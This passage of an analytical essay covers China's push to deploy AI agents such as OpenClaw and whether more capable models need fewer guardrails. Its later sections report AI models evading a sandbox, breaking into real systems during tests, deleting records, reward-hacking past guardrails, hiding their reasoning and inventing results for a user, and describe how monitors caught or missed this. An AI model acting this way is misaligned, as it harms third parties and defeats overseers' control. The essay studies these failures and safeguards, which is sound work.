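The plan's best-known goal is a penetration rate of over 70% by 2027. The Wire China describes this as the share of enterprises, in sectors such as healthcare and manufacturing, that have deployed AI agents in their workflows. The official wording is broader. In a statement from China's internet regulator, translated in Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents*, the 70% covers "next-generation intelligent terminals, agents, and other applications". Intelligent terminals are devices with AI built in, such as phones and cars. The 2030 goal, which the government's website gov.cn gives as over 90%, also combines devices and agents. Sales of new phones might therefore bring China much closer to both goals.

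Even if the target counts only enterprises, it doesn't measure reliability. A hospital whose agent fails at half its jobs counts as much as one whose agent almost never fails. In May 2026 three government agencies promised indicators for evaluating the development of agents, but didn't say whether these would include failure rates.

Local governments have tried to outdo the national goal. Chongqing Municipal Government's *重庆市推动“人工智能+”行动方案* (2025), the city's own AI+ plan, aims for over 70% by 2026, a year ahead of the national goal, and over 80% by 2027. Promising to meet the goal early gives officials a reason to be lenient about what they count.

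### Subsidies and cheap tokens

In March 2026, Chinese cities began to pay companies to use OpenClaw. Qi (2026), in *Preventing Safety Hazards in Utilizing Open-source AI Agent*, lists Hefei and Shenzhen among the cities with policies to support "raising lobsters", the Chinese nickname for running OpenClaw, which comes from its logo. According to Xiong's *Raising Claws*, Shenzhen's Longgang district covers 30% of what a company pays for AI models, with the subsidy capped at one million yuan a year.

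This subsidy lowers the cost of running an agent but not the cost of its mistakes. Take the earlier job that is worth $50 and costs $2 to run, and suppose the full $2 is spent on the model. If a failure costs $10, the subsidy lowers the break-even success rate from 20% to 19%. If a failure costs $1,000, the rate stays at about 95%. The district also subsidizes tokens whether or not the job succeeds, so an agent that needs three attempts receives more subsidy than one that needs only one.

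Chinese models were already cheap. Xiong reports that MiniMax's M2.5 costs $0.30 per million tokens and Claude Opus 4.6 costs $5, though the two score nearly the same on a coding benchmark. At M2.5's price, the idle agent whose heartbeats cost $720 a month would cost about $43.

Officials also treat the 40% rise in China's daily token use between the end of 2025 and March as a sign of adoption. But the Council on Foreign Relations estimates that an agent can use 5 to 30 times as many tokens per task as a chat conversation. If all use had started as chat, moving 10% of tasks to agents that use 5 times as many tokens, or 1.4% to agents that use 30 times as many, would explain the whole increase. Failed jobs use tokens too, so the figure is a poor measure of how much work agents completed.

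### Fear of missing out

On March 6 nearly a thousand people queued outside Tencent's headquarters in Shenzhen to have engineers install OpenClaw on their laptops. Catherine Thorbecke, a Bloomberg Opinion columnist writing in the Taipei Times, thought much of the hype was "pure fear of missing out". She also took the queues as evidence that ordinary people couldn't use the software without help, and Xiong's examples support this. Zou Hao, a lawyer, needed seven hours over two attempts to get OpenClaw running, and a content marketer gave up and used a packaged version from another company.

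By March 11, some people who had paid 500 yuan to have the agent installed had paid another 199 yuan to have it removed, according to Guiyang Evening News' *花500元安装的“龙虾”，有人已经花199元卸载了* (2026). They may have been disappointed with it, or official warnings may have frightened them, since the national cybersecurity team had issued an alert the evening before.

The number of installations also looks small compared with the publicity. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, the security firm SecurityScorecard counted 85,000 active installations in China in mid-March and 48,900 in the United States. China has about four times as many people, so the United States had more than twice as many installations per person. The count may miss installations behind firewalls and people who used a Chinese company's cloud version, but it doesn't support Xiong's claim that the craze taught hundreds of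 millions of people that AI can act as well as chat.

Thorbecke thought the fad might still be valuable to China even if it faded, because companies would build around agents and developers could use the results of real tasks to improve their models. That is a reasonable argument for tolerating a period of bad agents, provided someone records the failures and uses them.

### Warnings, bans and advice

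The restrictions began before the promotion ended. On February 5, a month before the Shenzhen queue, the industry ministry issued a warning through its vulnerability database about "relatively high security risks" in some versions of OpenClaw, according to Concordia AI's newsletter, AI Safety in China.

On March 10 the national cybersecurity emergency team, CNCERT, issued a broader alert. CNCERT called OpenClaw's default security settings "extremely fragile", according to *Agency warns of security risks in AI tool OpenClaw due to vulnerabilities* (Jiang, 2026). It named four hazards: hidden instructions in web pages, misread commands, malicious plugins and publicly known flaws in the software. Three of these mainly involve attackers, but misreading a command is an ordinary reliability failure. Such an error could delete emails and core production data, according to *CNCERT issues risk alert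 on OpenClaw as AI agent goes viral* (Global Times, 2026).

By the next day, state bodies were restricting their own staff. *China moves to curb use of OpenClaw AI at banks, state agencies* (2026), a Bloomberg report published in The Star, drew on unnamed people with knowledge of notices to government agencies and state-owned companies, including the largest banks. Some notices banned certain employees from installing OpenClaw on office computers, or on personal phones that used the company's network. One person said the ban extended to the families of military personnel. Other notices only required prior approval. The Wire China later described a broader ban than Bloomberg's sources had, one that applied generally to employees of state-owned enterprises and government agencies. Without the text of the notices, it is hard to tell how many people were banned.

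Meanwhile, Xiong writes, officials in Shenzhen's Futian district were using agents called "civic lobsters" to analyse residents' complaints and do a first check of permit applications. Each agent had to have a civil servant on duty as its "guardian". This rule is more useful than a general call for caution because it makes a named person responsible, although guardians can suffer from approval fatigue too.

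On March 13 a centre under the Ministry of Public Security warned that many installations were open to the internet. Within days the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency, published a "Safe Lobster Farming Manual". The manual covered effects on society as well as on users, and warned that attackers could hijack agents to spread disinformation and commit fraud. According to AI Safety in China, posts about the manual passed a million views on the social network RedNote.

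CNCERT and the Cyber Security Association of China published more practical guidance on March 22. They told individuals to install OpenClaw on a separate device or in an isolated environment, withhold administrator rights and keep sensitive personal data away from it, according to *Guidelines released to curb OpenClaw security risks* (Cui, 2026). Companies should have people oversee high-risk actions, according to The Wire China.

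The guidance is only advice, even on that last point. The state media report *China releases OpenClaw security guidance for users, cloud providers, developers* uses "recommends" and "advises" throughout. Oversight can also amount to very little in practice, as Anthropic's experiment with paid testers showed.

The advice to individuals would prevent many of the accidents that OpenClaw users had reported, but it would also make agents much less useful, since an assistant without access to private data can't sort its owner's email. Some people did buy separate computers for their agents, and the shopping site Tmall reported a 40% rise in computer sales in March. Buyers may have wanted a machine that could run all night as much as one that kept their files safe.

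### From advice to standards

China's main standards body for AI safety, TC260, drafted a guide to installing, configuring, using and removing OpenClaw. On March 20 it set up a working group on AI safety, and in April it listed agent safety among its priorities for the year. An industry alliance focused on cloud providers, collecting good practice and running security tests. Focusing on providers is sensible because one provider can change the default settings for thousands of customers who would not read a manual.

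On May 8 the internet regulator, the state planning commission and the industry ministry issued national measures on agents. Sinocism, a newsletter on Chinese politics that published the Chinese text beside a translation, renders their opening principle as treating safety, reliability and trustworthiness as "bottom-line requirements". The measures then list nineteen uses that the government wants to encourage:

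- **Research:** scientific exploration and help with research and development.
- **Industry:** manufacturing, energy and resources, transport, farming and finance.
- **Consumption:** consumer devices and apps, culture and tourism, and commercial services.
- **Public welfare:** education, healthcare, employment services and information services.
- **Government:** public services, courts, public safety, city management and public tenders.

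The section on limits calls for a clear line between decisions that only the user may make, decisions an agent may make with the user's authorisation, and decisions it may make alone. The user keeps the final say over all of them. The section also calls for developers to work on tools that detect, block and reverse an agent's improper actions.

How strictly the government supervises an agent will depend on its use. In sensitive sectors, regulators will decide which uses to permit and may require developers to register an agent, have it tested and recall it if it is faulty. For everyday entertainment and office work, the measures rely mainly on companies' self-assessments, reporting, platform rules and industry self-regulation. Luo, the Shanghai consultant who lost his clients' reports, was doing office work, so the lighter rules would probably apply to the sort of accident that made OpenClaw's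 failures famous in China.

The measures contain no penalties, effective date or maximum failure rate. Trivium China's *CAC, NDRC, and MIIT lay the groundwork for agent regulation* (2026) calls them "high-level" opinions. They set out what regulators should develop, including mandatory standards in healthcare, transport, media and public security. A developer's duties would come from those later rules or from laws already in force.

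| Date in 2026 | Measure | Addressed to | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 5 | Vulnerability database's warning | Users | Advice |
| March 10 | CNCERT's alert on four hazards | Institutions and individuals | Advice |
| By March 11 | Notices to state bodies and banks | Their staff | Binding; some ban, others require approval |
| Mid-March | Security ministry's manual | The public | Advice |
| March 22 | Guidance on safe use | Users, companies, cloud providers, developers | Advice |
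| May 8 | National measures on agents | Mainly regulators | Policy direction; detailed duties to follow |

"Controllable" also means more in Chinese policy than control by the user. The May measures call for agents to comply with "mainstream societal values" and promote compatibility with open-source chips and operating systems. China Policy's *standardising application and innovative development of AI agents* notes that, just over two weeks before the measures, the authorities blocked a foreign purchase of Manus, an AI agent company. An agent could satisfy the government on all these points and still be unreliable, for example by deleting its owner's files.

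### Whether the agents became more reliable

There are no national figures on how often agents in China fail, so the best evidence comes from tests of particular products. In the first quarter of 2026, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state-backed institute, tested agents that run on users' devices. The agents seldom produced harmful content, but many had trouble refusing unsafe or malicious tasks. China had spent years regulating what chatbots write, which may be why the agents did better on text than on actions.

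Competition to make OpenClaw easier to install doesn't seem to have made it safer. Tencent released QClaw on March 9, and Zhipu released AutoClaw the next day. Both removed most of the setup. In a small set of simulated attacks, both leaked credentials far more easily than OpenClaw itself, though the companies may have fixed the problems since. Haste may have caused these weaknesses, and the government's emphasis on adoption gave the companies another reason to hurry.

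Some officials want agents to be reliable as well as widely used. Liu Liehong, who heads the National Data Administration, said a good agent should be "an honest risk communicator and reliable solution provider", not just a flashy executor of any task. One user's agent in Xiong's account fell short of that standard by reporting five published social media posts when it had published three and making up the growth in followers.

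The policy has so far done more to spread agents than to make them reliable. Its targets and subsidies took effect at once, but the strictest parts of the May measures depended on rules that officials had yet to write. Geopolitechs calls the approach "deploy first, govern along the way". It could still work if testing and recalls are in place before hospitals and banks come to depend on agents, and the bans at state banks gave officials some time to do this.

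### Who decides in the United States

Peter Steinberger, OpenClaw's creator, told Bloomberg that people at some American companies might get fired for using it, while people at many Chinese companies might get fired for not using it. This is his impression, and it fits private Chinese companies better than state ones, since an employee of a state bank in Beijing could have got into trouble for installing OpenClaw.

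The clearer difference is who decides. American employers barred the tool on their own initiative, while Chinese authorities restricted it at state employers, gave everyone else advice, and let cities subsidise companies that built on it. When each company decides for itself, courts and legislators are left to deal with harm to people outside the company, because employers have less reason to consider it.

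American suppliers also made OpenClaw less attractive. Anthropic began charging Claude Code subscribers extra to use OpenClaw with their accounts, citing engineering constraints. The Council on Foreign Relations points out that this made OpenClaw less convenient to use while Anthropic was improving its own competing product, so the decision is poor evidence that Anthropic was being cautious about agents.

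### General intelligence in China

*Raising a Lobster* (Kalyani, 2026) expresses a common view when it contrasts American firms that spend hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres "chasing Artificial General Intelligence" with a China focused on adoption. This is a fair description of Chinese government policy, since the AI+ targets concern the use of AI and the May measures set no date for AGI.

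Two of China's leading AI developers, DeepSeek and Alibaba, have said they are pursuing artificial general intelligence (AGI). DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in 2024 that AGI was the company's destination and that this was a time for technical innovation more than for applications. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, told investors in February 2025 that AGI was the company's primary objective. That September, he described AGI as only a step toward superintelligence, AI that far surpasses human abilities.

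Alibaba also sells agents for everyday work. In March 2026, its chairman, Joe Tsai, told a Beijing audience about a colleague who had built four agents to run an artificial influencer who covers technology. One agent looked for trends in the news, another developed an argument, and the other two wrote and edited. Tsai called them "four virtual employees" and expected agents to disrupt a vast range of white-collar jobs. Like OpenAI, Alibaba is pursuing general intelligence while selling practical agents.

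Some Chinese experts don't expect AGI soon. In a December 2025 lecture, Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University estimated that truly autonomous and highly adaptive AGI was 15 to 20 years away. Anyone who accepts that estimate has a strong reason to focus on useful agents in the meantime. According to Geopolitechs, many Chinese experts also consider American fears of runaway agents overstated, because people can still limit an agent's computing, credit and permissions, or shut it down. Those are guardrails outside the model, and the argument holds only where someone has put them in place.

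## Whether more capable models need fewer guardrails

Limits outside the model would matter much less if more capable models stopped making the mistakes that those limits catch. If models become more reliable as they become more capable, a company that wants a dependable refund agent should build the most capable and general model it can. The race toward AGI would then be the fastest way to get useful agents, and separate work on reliability would delay them.

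### Evidence that reliability comes with capability

Agents now succeed at many tasks they failed at a few months ago. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives OpenAI's estimates of how often agents complete its research tasks without human help. On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the rate doubled from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October. On tasks that would take four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. OpenAI also reported in September that agents were handling increasingly complex work, so a shift to easier tasks probably doesn't explain the increase.

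Gains like these can make an agent worth using. In the earlier example of a $50 job that costs $2 to run, an agent breaks even at 20% success if each failure costs $10, so a rise from 13% to 35% makes it profitable. A company that loses $1,000 on each failure needs about 95% success, so the same rise would still leave the agent unprofitable.

Time horizons have also grown at higher success rates. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a series of posts on the forum LessWrong, lists METR's figures for GPT-5, which fall between those for two Claude models.

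| Model | Horizon at 50% success | Horizon at 80% success | 80% horizon as a share of the 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, early 2025 | 59 minutes | 15 minutes | 25% |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes | 25 minutes | 18% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 14 hours 30 minutes | 1 hour 3 minutes | 7% |

In about a year, the 80% horizon grew fourfold with no change in how METR defined success. The 50% horizon grew about fifteenfold, which suggests that reliability lagged behind. But METR's later confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon had a lower bound of 5.3 hours. At that value, the model's 80% horizon would be 20% of its 50% horizon, about the same share as GPT-5's. The evidence that both horizons grew is therefore stronger than the evidence that the gap between them widened. Inside OpenAI, according to Naam, the 80% horizon grew much more slowly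 from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted.

Rabanser and colleagues found that newer models also broke fewer rules in their simulated airline, and that most of the remaining violations were of low or moderate severity. They found that reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before answering, were generally more reliable than other models.

Most agents people pay for run on general models. OpenAI's Dots run on GPT-6 Astra, which can also do advanced mathematics, and OpenClaw users choose among general models such as Claude and Kimi. General ability helps even with a narrow job, because a customer asking for a refund may write in Portuguese, attach a photograph or complain about two orders at once. A company that spent five years building a model only for refunds might well have lost to one that waited for a good general model.

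### Whether the improvement is automatic

Better models could be more reliable because they are more capable, or because their developers also worked on reliability. In the Princeton tests, calibration and rule-following improved noticeably, while consistency and discrimination improved little. If reliability were a by-product of capability, its parts would probably have improved more evenly. Rabanser and colleagues suspect that developers trained specifically for calibration and rule-following, but can't confirm this because the companies keep their training methods secret.

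OpenAI found a clearer example in a model it had trained to work for very long periods. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models got worse at remembering instructions during long runs. After OpenAI trained the model specifically to remember instructions, it followed them for longer. Summer Yue's agent may have deleted her emails because of a similar failure, although in that case the harness seems to have lost the instruction.

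The companies racing toward AGI may still build the most reliable agents, because they have the money and staff to do both. But a firm can also rent a general model and work on the harness. Among the five best models on ShellBench, changing the harness typically affected success slightly more than changing the model. That comparison covers models available at the same time, and a year of progress in models would probably matter more. Settling which route is quicker would require comparing firms that started with the same model and divided their budgets differently.

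### How close to perfect a model has to be

Rabanser and colleagues accept that an agent that always succeeds is perfectly consistent, and that it can be perfectly calibrated by always reporting complete confidence. They compare it to a program that sorts job applicants without mistakes, which can't make more mistakes about one group than another. But they think the point has little practical relevance, because current agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks and researchers keep designing harder tests as models improve.

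The first part of this reply is right about today's agents, but an agent doesn't have to be perfect for its success rate to guarantee high consistency. By the group's formula, outcome consistency is at least (2a − 1)², where a is the average success rate. GPT-6 Astra's 62.5% success rate on ShellBench therefore guarantees a consistency of only 0.06. The guaranteed minimum rises to 0.36 for an agent that succeeds 80% of the time, 0.81 at 95% and 0.96 at 99%.

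The second part is weaker for a company whose work stays the same, such as issuing refunds, because its tasks don't have to get harder the way researchers' tests do. Suppose an agent succeeds at 80% of one-hour tasks and its time horizon then doubles. Under the half-life model, its failure rate on one-hour tasks falls from 20% to about 11%. If the company gives it two-hour tasks instead, it still fails 20% of the time. The company can therefore use a better model to reduce failures or to take on longer tasks, and the reply applies mainly to companies that choose longer tasks.

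Rabanser and colleagues recommend higher standards of reliability for agents that work with less supervision. A company tempted to save money by removing the reviewer once its model improves would therefore also raise the standard that the model needs to meet.

A 99% success rate does not limit the damage an agent can do in the other 1% of cases. An agent can do more damage as it gets better at working around obstacles, and OpenAI's long-running model is an example. Staff told it to post some results only in Slack, an office chat service, but the instructions for the public benchmark it was working on called for posting them on GitHub. The model followed the benchmark's instructions and spent about an hour getting around its sandbox restrictions to do so. Earlier models had given up when they met those restrictions, so their apparent obedience had come partly from a lack of persistence and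 skill.

### Break-ins during tests

In September 2026 Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which covers four cases where its models broke into real computer systems during tests. In each test, a model had to retrieve a hidden piece of information from a fictional target. The models were told there was no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected.

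Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it was part of the exercise because it shared a name with the fictional one. The model downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. Claude Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's most capable models at the time, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, and 15 real systems installed it. An internal research model broke into other organisations' systems but stopped when it realised they were real. The fourth case, which Anthropic has studied less closely, involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

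In July, Anthropic described the first three incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. It later decided that it had relied too much on what the models wrote. Anthropic reran Mythos 5 from various points in the record, editing the evidence to make it clearer that the systems were real. The model became more likely to mention possible harm but behaved much the same, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous.

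The company identified two faults in the models, biased reasoning and recklessness. The models interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and they were willing to cause harm to finish the task.

The models in these tests had instructions to attack a target and ran without the safeguards on Anthropic's products, so the results don't show how often an office agent would do something similar. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use. It searched about 481 million records and found no other cases as serious, but these figures can't be used to calculate a failure rate, because Anthropic deliberately included many runs in which a break-in was never possible. It also used Claude for part of the search. METR has agreed to investigate the incidents independently.

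The UK's AI Security Institute also recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models during cybersecurity tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). Most involved Anthropic's Mythos 5, and two involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Without the number of attempts, these counts can't show which company's models are safer.

Newer models can be less prone to severe harm than older ones. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 test, that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. This improvement gives some support to the view that newer models need less restraint, but Anthropic thinks it came from changes to its training, including more training aimed at good behaviour. The newer models also acted harmfully only after stating that the environment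 was simulated, which was true this time, so the test can't show what they would do to a real company.

The models' training failed to stop the four incidents, but a much simpler measure, an ordinary network restriction, would probably have prevented them all. Anthropic believes they would not have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended.

### When a laboratory can't control its own model

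A laboratory can use a model for research before it is fit for customers, but only if staff can control it. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen sources who said that many employees no longer believe their companies' strongest models can be released safely. The sources said both companies have unreleased models that are far more powerful than their public ones and have been difficult or impossible to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders think the problem can be fixed, while others want the companies to stop training new models.

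An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", that the company might slow down or hold back even at a cost, and that it had delayed part of a recent model's training to improve security. Neither spokesperson disputed that control is a serious problem. It is impossible to tell how many employees share the views Mills describes, and worried employees may be more willing than others to talk to a reporter. The companies also have a commercial interest in appearing to have the problem under control.

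Some people have voiced similar concerns under their own names. Fortune (2026) quotes Marks, a researcher who was leaving Anthropic, as saying that researchers have only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior". Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules. Pachocki has little obvious commercial reason to ask for rules that would restrict his employer, although rules that bound every company would also slow its competitors.

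Concerns about control have already affected what OpenAI releases. In August 2026, it slowed the release of its Astra model after finding potentially critical cybersecurity risks. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Sam Altman wrote that the company had always promised to act if "capabilities were outstripping the pace of safety and alignment". That same month, Anthropic said it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported that in early September, OpenAI announced it would soon release Astra broadly but limit its strongest cybersecurity abilities to trusted testers at first.

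The delay shows that a laboratory can have a model that is good enough to sell and still be unable to sell all of it. It doesn't show that the race toward AGI has stopped producing useful agents, because the delay lasted only weeks and customers did get a more capable model.

Research can stop for the same reason. OpenAI paused its staff's access to the long-running model after seeing failures that earlier tests had missed, and restored limited access only after adding safeguards. So even a developer that cares only about general intelligence, and never intends to sell an agent, is limited in practice by how well it can control its models.

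### Reliability and good aims

Rabanser and colleagues warn that a reliable agent, one that is consistent, robust and well calibrated, can still pursue goals that conflict with what its user intends.

If the gym-booking agent always got its owner a place by cancelling a stranger's, and correctly predicted that this would work 99% of the time, it would score almost perfectly on consistency and calibration. Making it more reliable would be worse for everyone else at the gym, but its safety score would fall only if somebody had thought to write a rule against cancelling other people's bookings.

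It is also common for an agent to try to do what its user wants and still make a mistake, such as sending a contract to the wrong client. Better tools, clearer instructions or a stronger model can fix that sort of error, but they won't necessarily fix bad aims.

It can be hard to tell from a single incident whether an agent made a mistake or had a bad aim. One test is to give the agent the information it lacked and see whether it behaves differently. When Anthropic added clues that the attack was unauthorised, Claude Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often, so missing information explains a good part of what it did. Mythos 5 mostly carried on when the evidence became clearer, so its behaviour is harder to explain as a mistake. The models' fault was their willingness to cause damage to complete the assigned task. Anthropic found no sign that any of them had goals beyond that task or tried to hide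 what they had done.

More capability could make this problem worse. Mills reports that as models become more capable, they get better at cheating to get a high score in reinforcement learning, sometimes by bypassing guardrails. They may also become harder to supervise. According to Mills's sources, the most advanced internal models sometimes hide or misrepresent their reasoning. Outsiders can't test those models, so this evidence is weaker than a published experiment.

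### Which guardrails would carry over

Most product guardrails are designed to catch mistakes. A far more capable system might look for ways around them, or explain a harmful action so convincingly that its supervisor approves it. Guardrails are most likely to keep working if they don't rely on the agent's honesty or on a person's ability to judge its work.

| Guardrail | What would probably still work | What would weaken it |
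|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | Keeping passwords and data entirely out of the agent's reach | The agent finds a spare key that its owner overlooked |
| Sandbox | Full isolation from outside networks | A more capable agent is likelier to find a flaw in the sandbox |
| Approval | A few large decisions that a person understands | The work is too technical to judge, or the agent misdescribes it |
| Checks by another model | Blocking dangerous actions whatever reason the agent gives | The agent's reasoning persuades the checker |
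| Backups | Restoring files from copies that the agent can't alter | The harm is a leak or falls on somebody else |
| Spending limits | A cap that a separate payment system enforces | The agent can do more damage with each dollar |

Anthropic tested several checks on the three incidents it had studied closely. Its new monitors, which can block actions while an agent is working, reliably caught this kind of behaviour. The checker in Claude Code's auto mode would have blocked two of the three incidents. Another monitor, which reads a model's reasoning afterwards, missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led it to classify the systems as simulated. Auto mode's checker can't be misled this way because it sees the agent's actions but not its reasoning.

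Approving actions one at a time is unlikely to be enough for agents that work for days. OpenAI found that every step in a long run can look acceptable even when nobody would have approved the result. It now has a monitor that follows the whole run and can pause the agent and alert the user. When OpenAI replayed a small set of earlier failures, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the harmful actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be minor. This shows that guardrails can improve along with models, but OpenAI built these safeguards after seeing the failures, so a new kind of failure might get past them.

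All of this evidence comes from models that, according to Mills, don't yet surpass people in virtually every field. One researcher told Mills that if models become smarter than people, "they will in fact be able to trick us successfully". Keeping a computer disconnected from the network would still restrict such a model, but asking a person to approve its actions might not.

### Whether limited tools stay limited

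If highly capable agents are hard to control, companies could build more limited tools instead of pursuing general intelligence. The writer Gwern Branwen argued in "Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs" (2016) that competition would make this difficult. Gwern used "tool" to mean a system that gives people information and leaves the actions to them, like a map program that suggests a route but doesn't drive the car.

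Gwern gave two main reasons to expect AI agents to outcompete AI tools. A system that waits for a person is slower and more expensive than one that acts by itself. Acting also makes a system more capable, because it can choose which data to look at, run experiments and decide how to use its computing power. A company that keeps its AI as a tool may therefore lose to a competitor that lets its AI act.

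The first reason depends on what failures cost and who pays for them. In the earlier example where each failure costs $1,000, a company that pays $15 for each review earns more than a competitor that skips review if the agent succeeds 90% of the time. At 99%, the competitor earns more, $37.50 per job compared with $30.50, so better models can remove the financial reason for review. If customers or strangers bear the $1,000 loss, the competitor earns more at either success rate.

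Events since 2016 fit Gwern's prediction fairly well. Claude Code began by asking for permission before most actions and now works for much longer without asking, and many OpenClaw users gave their agents full access to their computers. But most of the companies that Pan and colleagues interviewed in 2025 had fixed the order of their agents' steps in advance. There is pressure to give agents more autonomy, but some buyers resist it when mistakes are expensive for them.

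Eric Drexler, an engineer then at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, offered an alternative in "Reframing Superintelligence" (2019). He argued that AI could reach very high levels of ability through a large collection of services, each doing a bounded task with limited time and resources. One service might translate documents, another might design circuits, and others might develop new services. The collection as a whole would be general, but no single system would need broad, long-term goals.

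A bounded service is a better answer to Gwern than keeping AI as a tool, because it can still act. An agent can book a flight without asking for approval at every click if it has a fixed budget, can use only certain websites and stops when it has the ticket. The company gets most of the speed that Gwern expected from autonomy without giving the agent an open-ended job.

Unlike in Drexler's picture, one general model now does the translating, the circuit design and much else. Because the model can do far more than any one job requires, the limits on a service have to come from its harness and permissions. The Anthropic incidents show why a narrow assignment isn't enough, since each model had one specific thing to find and went far outside the exercise to look for it. Commercial pressure also works against narrow services, as OpenAI's promise that Dots can "handle everything" suggests.

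Mills describes a proposal, similar to Drexler's idea, in which companies would keep their most capable models to themselves and sell products based on them for office work, science, mathematics and other fields. Customers would not have direct access to the full models, which would reduce opportunities for misuse, but the companies' staff would still have to control the models.
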